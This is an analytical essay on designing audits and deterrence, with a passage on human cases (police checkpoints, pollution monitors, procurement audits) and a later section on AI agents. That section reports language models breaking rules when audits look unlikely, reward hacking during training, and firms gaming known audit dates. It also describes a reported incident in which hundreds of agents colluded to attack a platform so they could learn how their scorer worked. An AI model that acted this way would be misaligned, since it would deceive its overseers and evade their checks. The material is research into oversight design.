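*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) studied a crackdown on drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The trial began in 2010 and involved 223 police stations, 76 of them controls. Drunk drivers there had little to fear from the police before the trial. Even during it, surveyors who spent 925 nights at control stations saw police run a checkpoint on only seven of those nights.

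Before the random assignment, each police chief picked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. At 75 stations, police set up checkpoints only at the best place, on the best day of the week where possible. At the other 72, they rotated between the three places on random days. Stations were assigned one to three checkpoints a week for one to three months, but police carried out only about 63% of the checkpoints that surveyors went to observe.

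Across all stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% during the crackdown and the 90 days after it. Most of the reduction came from the rotating checkpoints, which reduced accidents by 35% and deaths by 36%, although the effect on deaths is less certain (p = 0.08). Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The 17% and 25% figures are averages over both designs, according to the paper's tables, although its abstract presents them as the effects of rotation.

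Drivers seem to have learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. Police caught an average of about 1.3 drunk car drivers and motorcyclists per checkpoint. At fixed locations that number fell by about 0.1 each week of the campaign, while at rotating ones it hardly changed.

Unlike the Chilean vendors, drivers in Banerjee and colleagues' model have a reason to probe. Each night, a potential drunk driver chooses one of three roads or stays at home. Driving drunk risks an encounter with the police but shows the driver whether they are on that road, while staying at home reveals nothing. This is the bandit problem described earlier, with three risky arms and a safe one, and the researchers believe they are the first to use it to study policing.

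The model, fitted to records of accidents and arrests, gives estimates of the drivers' beliefs. At the start, drivers who knew that a crackdown was under way would have expected a checkpoint on 14.5% of nights on the best road, 11.9% on the second and 6.2% on the third. They also expected crackdowns to be short, with a one in five chance of ending each night.

Drivers revised their beliefs about the first and third roads almost immediately, but took longer to revise their beliefs about the second. In the simulated fixed-checkpoint areas, drivers soon tried the third road, met no police and kept using it. They largely avoided the second road, although there were no police there either. An overseer may therefore benefit from fear of audits that it never carries out, as long as agents don't test that fear.

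A final checkpoint on the second road, just after the crackdown, gives some support for this. Police there caught 32% fewer drunk drivers in the fixed-checkpoint areas than in the control areas, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the rotating areas, they caught 63% fewer.

The model assumes that people can learn about checkpoints only by driving drunk. But sober drivers could see them too, because police stopped only about 13% of passing vehicles. Friends could also have passed on the news. Banerjee and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in arrests in the days after each checkpoint, which fast-spreading news might cause, and didn't find one.

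Changes in traffic could explain some of the fall in accidents. Far fewer vehicles used the roads with checkpoints, and drunk drivers made up only 2–3% of traffic, so many sober people must have stayed away as well. Perhaps they had no licence, or wanted to avoid delays and harassment. The accident records don't show whether anyone had been drinking.

As in Chile, the unpredictable schedule also covered more places. The trial didn't include a group of stations that rotated their checkpoints on a published timetable, which would have helped to separate the effect of unpredictability from the effect of wider coverage.

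### Would an announced crackdown work better?

Banerjee and colleagues used their model to find the best way to spread 20 checkpoints over up to 120 days. They considered both drivers with the beliefs the researchers had estimated in Rajasthan and drivers who knew from long experience roughly how often the police would check and for how long.

| Drivers' beliefs | Start announced? | Best length | Share of checkpoints on the best road | Fall in drink-driving |
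|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Accurate on average | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Accurate on average | Yes | More than 22 days | Anything from 5% to 95% | 100% |

In the model, drivers who understand the policy are easier to deter than drivers who have to discover it. This is a reason for an overseer to publish its policy and keep only the individual draws secret. It also helps explain why the best crackdown in Rajasthan was so long, since drivers needed time to learn that the police were serious.

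The exact figures are not very reliable because they depend on how much drivers dislike meeting the police. The estimate of that dislike is 72,130, with a standard error of 63,014, on a scale where the value of driving drunk is close to zero. If drivers dislike meeting the police that much, almost any known risk of a checkpoint is enough to keep them sober. A real campaign would also need drivers to believe the announcement. Banerjee and colleagues point out that police might be tempted to announce crackdowns and never run them, which people would eventually notice.

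### Cleaner air on monitored days

Many air-quality monitors in the United States run only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency has published on its website. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days. A six-day cycle passes through every day of the week, so monitored and unmonitored days should have the same pollution on average. Zou found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days.

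The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that between 2001 and 2013, pollution near monitors that did not run every day was 1.6% higher on average on unmonitored days. The gap rose to over 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when the same county's air had recently been good. It also disappeared after a local agency shut a monitor down permanently. This pattern is hard to explain by weather or chance, since neither depends on how close a county is to breaking the law.

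An area that exceeds the limit has to adopt a plan to clean up its air, which can require expensive equipment. Zou found that cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped polluters coordinate the reductions. The American Economic Association notes that the counties with the largest gaps are often centres of mining and wood-product manufacturing.

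The schedule wasn't random, and the agents knew it without having to probe. The case therefore shows how agents respond to a predictable schedule, but not what they can learn by testing.

The inspector general's office repeated the comparison with data from 2014 to 2020. Near monitors that ran one day in three, pollution was about 9% higher on days when they were off. The result for monitors on the six-day cycle was inconclusive, so the office did not directly reproduce Zou's finding. When the office looked at sites individually, the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days at 36% of sites with intermittent schedules, compared with 4% of sites meant to run daily. At some sites, the air was cleaner when the monitor was off.

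Pollution near the daily monitors was also about 4% higher when they were off. These interruptions had no published timetable, so polluters would have found it hard to plan around them. State and local agencies run the monitors and may switch them off when they expect bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a test of whether the timing of shutdowns matches expected changes in air quality. An earlier EPA analysis had found that 79 of 1,343 particle monitors were offline disproportionately often on high-pollution days. Some shutdowns may have innocent reasons, and the inspector general's office stresses that its results don't show deliberate misconduct at any particular site.

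The EPA has agreed to share the schedule only with monitoring agencies and their laboratories. The dates still aren't random, so a factory that learns one can find the rest by counting in six-day steps. The local agencies, which may want low readings, will still have the full list. Random dates would keep factories from working out the schedule, but an agency could still switch off its own monitor.

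### Restaurants that see the inspector coming

Agents can sometimes anticipate an inspection without a timetable. Matthew Makofske studied hygiene inspections in Las Vegas, where a single casino resort may house many restaurants. An inspector who visits several of them in one trip surprises only the first, because word can reach the others before the inspector does. Makofske found fewer violations at inspections that restaurants could anticipate.

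Here, an inspector's arrival at one target raises the chance of an inspection next door. In the earlier example, where an inspector visits two of four plants, a visit to one plant could instead mean that another was safe from inspection. Both patterns help the agent, because a restaurant with ten minutes' warning can throw out spoiled food, and a plant that knows the inspector is elsewhere can break the rules.

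Nobody randomised the order of these inspections, and inspector fatigue might explain part of the difference. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel found that food-safety inspectors report fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day, so restaurants later in an inspector's round might look cleaner even if they had no warning.

Some of the cleaning may also do good, since an oven scrubbed because an inspector is next door is still clean the next day. Warnings do more harm when violators can quickly stop and restart a violation, as with the plant's smoke filter.

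### After the police leave

In a 1990 review of 18 police crackdowns, Lawrence Sherman found that 15 appeared to reduce offending at first. The effect often faded while the crackdown continued, but in some cases it lasted after the police left, which is called residual deterrence. Sherman proposed short crackdowns that move from place to place, so that police leave each place before the effect wears off and benefit from offenders' remaining caution.

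None of this was randomised. Police tend to crack down when a problem is unusually bad, and such problems often ease by themselves, so a drop that outlasts a crackdown may be partly a return to normal. Banerjee and colleagues add that other studies have found that the effects of crackdowns disappear quickly.

Their own trial provides better evidence, because crackdowns were assigned to areas at random. In the areas with rotating checkpoints, night-time accidents were as far below the control level in the 90 days after the crackdown as during it. Drivers had no direct sign that the crackdown had ended, and going a while without meeting a checkpoint had been common even during it.

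Learning by probing also helps to explain why the effect lasts. In the model, drivers who have stopped driving drunk no longer test whether the police are there, so they only gradually become less sure that a crackdown is still going on. Those who still drive drunk find out sooner that it has ended. Banerjee and colleagues describe a slow return to drink-driving after the campaign.

### Why a past audit matters in a lottery

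The Brazilian audit lottery is the closest real example of random audits at a published rate. Federal auditors checked how the chosen municipalities had spent federal money. If the draws are independent, a mayor learns nothing from one audit about the chance of the next.

In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with others that the lottery had picked for the first time. Auditors found 8% less corruption in the places with an earlier audit. Chance had decided which places had been audited earlier, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

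Avis and colleagues argue that audits taught officials about the consequences of corruption. A past audit raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%. After fitting a model of politicians' choices to the data, they attributed most of the fall in corruption to politicians expecting worse consequences if caught, apart from the risk of losing an election.

The plant example shows how this can happen with the audit rate unchanged. At a known rate of 10%, a false report is worth nothing on average to a manager who expects to lose 9 if caught. If seeing an audit up close raises that estimate to 12, the value of a false report falls to 0.9 − 1.2, or −0.3. The manager then stops cheating, even while believing that another audit is no more likely than before.

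Even when the audit rate is published, therefore, agents may still be unsure how severe the penalty is or what auditors can detect, and they can learn about both from an audit. Participants in the laboratory tax games had less to learn because they knew the fine in advance. This may be one reason the bomb-crater effect seen in some of those games didn't appear in Brazil.

Another possible explanation is that officials who had been through one audit were better at hiding corruption from the next. Avis and colleagues measured corruption from the auditors' reports, so they would have missed whatever the auditors missed. This kind of learning would not have shown up in the Chilean inspectors' records either. Voters may also have replaced some of the mayors whom the first audit exposed, although in the model elections matter much less than the threat of legal action.

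### Do more audits always deter more?

In the basic model of deterrence, a higher audit rate always makes a violation less attractive. A second Brazilian study, by Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig, tested this using an experiment in which the government temporarily raised the annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points in randomly chosen municipalities. The share of local procurement processes with irregularities fell by about 15 percentage points.

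The results from Rajasthan are similar but less clear. Accidents fell more at stations with more frequent checkpoints, although the estimates are too noisy to show by how much. At fixed locations, police made fewer arrests per night when checkpoints were more frequent. Since fixed checkpoints had no clear effect on accidents, many of the drunk drivers no longer caught there had probably switched to other roads rather than stayed sober.

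Chile is the only one of these cases in which more visits were associated with more violations, and that result may be due to chance. Even if it is, the tricks vendors learned show how the basic model can fail. The deterrence threshold applies to the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, and extra audits raise that probability only if agents can't move or conceal the violation.

Suppose the plant's regulator doubles its audit rate from 10% to 20%, and the manager learns from the extra audits how to get 60% of false reports past an audit. The chance of detection is then 20% × 0.4, or 8%. A false report that used to be worth nothing is now worth $200 on average, and the regulator is paying for twice as many audits.

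Random dates don't prevent this kind of learning, because every audit shows the agent something about the auditor's methods. Okat's model suggests that the risk is greatest when agents face the same method many times. An overseer that audits often may therefore need to vary what its inspectors check as well as when they arrive. In Chile, inspectors could have opened the coolers on some visits and asked for proof of the catch date on others.

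## Tests and incidents with AI agents

Researchers have recently tested AI systems by telling them how likely an audit is, or by training them under audits so that the penalties shape their behaviour. These tests more often measure how the systems respond to an audit policy than how they learn what it is.

### Telling a model the odds

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had each of twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest offer was $2,800, but the cheapest from a supplier with the environmental certificate named in a state regulation was $5,200. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and what they told the model about enforcement.

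Breaking the rule saves $2,400. If the company keeps that saving when it pays a fine, the deterrence thresholds are as follows.

| Chance of an audit, as described to the model | Fine | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | $2,400 | 100% |
| "Possible" | $4,800 | 50% |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | 33% |

When the prompt said only that the regulation existed, half of the models complied less often with the unlikely audit and small fine than with no mention of enforcement. Compliance fell from 93% to 40% for Kimi K2.5 and from 60% to 8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the prompt said that the regulation required certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time with no fine mentioned, 34% of the time with the small fine, and every time with the large one. Five other models always complied with this stricter wording, even with the small fine.

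Publishing an audit rate below the threshold can therefore backfire, because some models that would have obeyed the rule start to consider whether breaking it is worth the risk. The theory doesn't predict this because it assumes that agents always consider this.

The researchers also told models what had happened to another company's agent. Under weak enforcement, news that the agent had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. News that it had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, statistically significant in only two models. Bayes' rule predicts this asymmetry when audits are rare, as in the earlier example of a fixed secret rate. The models may instead have taken the news as a sign of what was normal or acceptable.

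The likelihood of an audit and the size of the fine rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. With 25 trials per condition, each percentage is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The models never saw the consequences of their own choices, so they couldn't learn about the audits by testing them.

Models may also struggle to work out what an audit rule implies. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and misleading reports of the factors behind an answer. When the researchers listed the expected payoff of each report, the models nearly always chose the most profitable one. They hid factors if the audit rate rose in proportion to what they reported, and told the truth if the rate didn't depend on the report. When the researchers described only the rule, the models chose the truthful report much less often.

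The same paper calculated the best response in 600 simulated cases. If every factor had at least a 10% chance of an audit regardless of the report, truthful reporting was best in 98.4% of the cases. This supports the earlier advice to audit some unflagged reports as well as flagged ones.

### Training a model under audits

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores its answers as a stand-in for human judgement. The language model may learn to get high scores without giving better answers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether random audits during training reduce this problem. An audited answer received a score from more accurate reward models, minus a fine if its original score had been much too high.

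The researchers compared audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20% while keeping the expected fine the same. Two other language models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training. They chose the new answers 66.6% of the time with no audits, 67.2% with rare audits and heavy fines, and 71.4% with frequent audits and light fines.

This matches what Teodorescu and colleagues found in people, but probably for a different reason. The training method makes well-scored answers more likely and fined ones less likely, without estimating an audit rate, so when audits are rare, a few huge fines dominate the updates. More audits also give the model more accurate scores to learn from. To check this, the researchers audited 5% of answers but imposed no fines. The preference rate rose only to 68.0%, compared with about 71% when they added fines.

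Random audits improved the model about as much per audit as audits targeted at suspicious answers. Targeting also made the number of audits harder to control, because the share of answers that triggered one rose from a planned 5% to 8.2% as the model changed. Slightly more answers than expected fell just short of triggering an audit. This could be an early sign that the model was learning the rule, but the difference from random audits could be due to chance. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the random audit rate stayed fixed throughout each run.

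### An auditor that learns too

In Agarwal and colleagues' game, both the solver and the auditor that oversees it are models in training. The solver writes code for a programming problem or declines to answer. The auditor either writes a test that it expects the code to fail or lets the code pass.

As in the basic inspection game, a harsher penalty for the solver reduces auditing in equilibrium, and the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's payoffs. That share is (c − a)/(c + f), where c is the auditor's reward for catching an error, a is the cost of an audit and f is the penalty for a false alarm. With c = 50 and a = 1, 98% of answers are good if false alarms carry no penalty, but only 82% are good if the penalty is 10. Penalizing false alarms makes the auditor more reluctant to check, so the solver gives more bad answers.

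Training doesn't reliably lead to this equilibrium, so the researchers added a controller that switches between eight sets of rewards and favours those that have worked best. The controller assigns 1 to a correct answer that passes, 0.5 to a caught error, −1 to a missed error and a small positive value to declining to answer. Over 80 rounds of training, the share of wrong responses fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Three comparison methods with fixed rewards ended at about 60%.

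The solver gave wrong answers to 57% of 400 new programming tasks, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. But it declined far more often and solved fewer tasks. It scored below even the original, untrained model on the researchers' own measure of value. Each method had only one training run, so luck may explain part of the gap. The main experiments also changed several rewards at once, so they don't show whether harsher penalties reduce auditing in practice.

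### Same budget, different behaviour

*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies agents that can stop an unsafe task by reporting it. The agents share a reward for completed tasks, so the whole team loses reward when one of them reports. Random audits penalize agents that stayed silent about unsafe work.

These fines may make reporting the best policy but still be too low for a team to learn it. Suppose four agents witness an unsafe task worth 1 to the team, and each agent that stays silent faces an expected fine of 0.375, or 1.5 in total for all four. The team earns 0 if all four report and loses 0.5 on average if all four stay silent. But if only one agent reports, the team loses the task's reward of 1 and saves only 0.375 in expected fines. Training that changes behaviour gradually therefore pushes that agent back towards silence. The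 first report benefits the team only if the expected fines for all four agents total more than 4.

The test used teams of 64 agents, controlled by small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent. The table compares three ways of using the same audit budget. A run succeeded if the agents stopped more than 99% of unsafe tasks and still completed at least 90% of legitimate ones.

| How the auditor spread its audits | Unsafe tasks completed | Successful runs |
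|---|---|---|
| Enough on one group to make it report first, then the next | 57.4% | 22 of 192 |
| To deter the most profitable coalition of silent agents | 99.6% | 0 of 192 |
| The same rate for every agent | 99.98% | 0 of 192 |

The best method made reporting worthwhile for one group regardless of what the others did. Once that group reported, no one gained by staying silent about the tasks it witnessed, so the next group needed fewer audits. This is similar to the earlier argument for crackdowns, that a small budget deters more people if the overseer concentrates it. At four times the budget, there was no clear difference between the first two methods in the experiment.

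Even the best method usually failed, partly because agents almost never tried reporting. With the typical starting network, a batch of training episodes had an 82% chance of containing no report of an unsafe task. The agents had the reverse of the plant manager's problem, because they needed to test complying. They were far simpler than language models, and their audit rates stayed fixed.

None of the studies found here tests a language model against an audit rate that changes over time. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) compares two fixed notices about verification. Agarwal and colleagues come closest, because their auditor's behaviour changes as it learns, but they don't measure what the solver learns about it. The prediction that a slowly changing secret rate makes probes more informative therefore hasn't been tested directly on language models. A simple test would have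 a model file a long series of reports under strict and lax audit regimes, and compare switching slowly between the regimes with drawing one at random for each report.

### Random dates that everyone knows

A random audit schedule can still be predictable. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a firm that reports on its system's behaviour in each of 12 rounds. The auditor checks the reports from four rounds chosen at random. A dishonest report overstates the result by 5 percentage points. The researchers ran each case 30 times.

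| What the firm knows and does | Runs with a detection | Average rounds before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the four dates and is honest only then | None | Never detected |
| Knows only the rule and is always dishonest | All | 1.3 |
| Knows only the rule and is honest on dates it guesses | All | 2.1 |

Once the firm knows the dates, a random schedule is as predictable as a fixed one. Keeping the draw private makes the dates unpredictable again, even though the firm knows the rule. A firm that guesses four dates avoids detection only if all four are right, a 1 in 495 chance.

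The benchmark also includes an auditor that audits on two fixed dates and, if it finds a large discrepancy, audits every later round. Against a firm that is always dishonest, this leaves half as much misreporting unaudited as four scheduled audits do. But a firm that knows the two dates is honest on both, so the auditor never adds more audits and ten rounds go unaudited. An agent that can predict the first audits can therefore easily exploit an audit rate that responds to past results.

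A private draw doesn't help if the audit is too weak. The auditor allowed for sampling error, which is larger when a report covers fewer cases. For reports based on 100 cases, the allowance was about 10 points, so the 5-point overstatement passed every ordinary check. When reports had to cover at least 500 cases, the first audit caught the overstatement.

Much of this follows from the design. The auditor knows the true figure, so it catches an always-dishonest firm the first time it checks a report based on enough cases. The simulated firms follow fixed plans, have no gains or penalties, and learn nothing from the audits, so the benchmark shows what a firm could do if it knew the audit dates, but not whether a real firm would discover them or stop misreporting if it couldn't.

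*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that sampled audits can understate an agent's violations if the agent can tell beforehand that an action will be audited, and that more auditing does not fix this.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents shared information that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. About 700 of them joined the attack.

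Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They believed the scorer would check both whether their answers were correct and how they had reached them. METR concludes that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers.

METR's records on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour support this, but not conclusively. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) reports that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. But 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most agents had both aims.

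These violations resemble probes, because the agents broke rules partly to learn about a check they expected to face. They also shared what they learned, as the copies did in the earlier arithmetic. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Some of these agents thought they had already done something that would disqualify them, so they had little left to lose. A manager facing dismissal has the same reason to commit a second violation.

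OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents had reached their answers, but the belief that it did gave agents a reason to attack. In Rajasthan, by contrast, fear of checkpoints that didn't exist seemed to keep some drunk drivers off the road.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. It describes these systems as often unreliable. A small part of the agents' activity was also missing from the data. The incident wasn't an experiment, so it can't show how the agents would have behaved under a different audit policy.

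### When belief in an audit encourages an attack

Graber models the incident as a *mean field game*, in which many similar agents respond to the overall state of the group rather than to particular individuals. In the simplest version, an agent attacks if it thinks the probability that the scorer checks its methods is above h/(h + s), where h is the hourly risk of detection it expects during an attack and s is the hourly rate at which it expects an attack to secure a passing score despite the check.

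In one of Graber's best-fitting versions, h is 0.1% an hour. Six discoveries that the agents shared raised s from 0.01% to 0.64%, which lowered the belief needed for an attack from 91% to 14%. Agents crossed the threshold at different times because their beliefs differed.

This reverses the usual effect of expecting an audit. The plant's manager complies if they believe audits are frequent enough, because they can't alter the results. Graber's agents think they can interfere with the evidence, so the more strongly they believe in the check, the more they gain from attacking it. An overseer can remove this incentive by keeping the evidence out of the agents' reach. The overseer can also make the attack more likely to be detected. Raising h from 0.1% to 1% after the six discoveries would lift the threshold from 14% to 61%.

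Graber set out to explain six features of the incident, and the model matches five of them. But Graber chose the model's parameters to fit that one incident and entered the times of the discoveries as inputs instead of predicting them. The fit therefore doesn't show that the proposed remedies would have prevented the attack.

Graber also argues that the possibility of detection deters less over time unless detection sometimes happens and agents can see it, because agents that watch others attack for days without consequences will lower their estimate of the risk. The model doesn't test this argument, since its agents treat the risk as a known constant and don't learn.

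The comment fits the Bayesian account of a fixed secret rate. If any penalty would have been immediate and visible, an agent that starts with Beta(1, 9) beliefs and sees 90 others go unpunished would lower its estimate of the rate from 10% to 1%.

In July, the agents had no detections to learn from, because OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert on 19 July, about a week after their activity had died down. An agent can't learn from a penalty that comes after its run has ended, and later agents can learn from it only if they hear about it.
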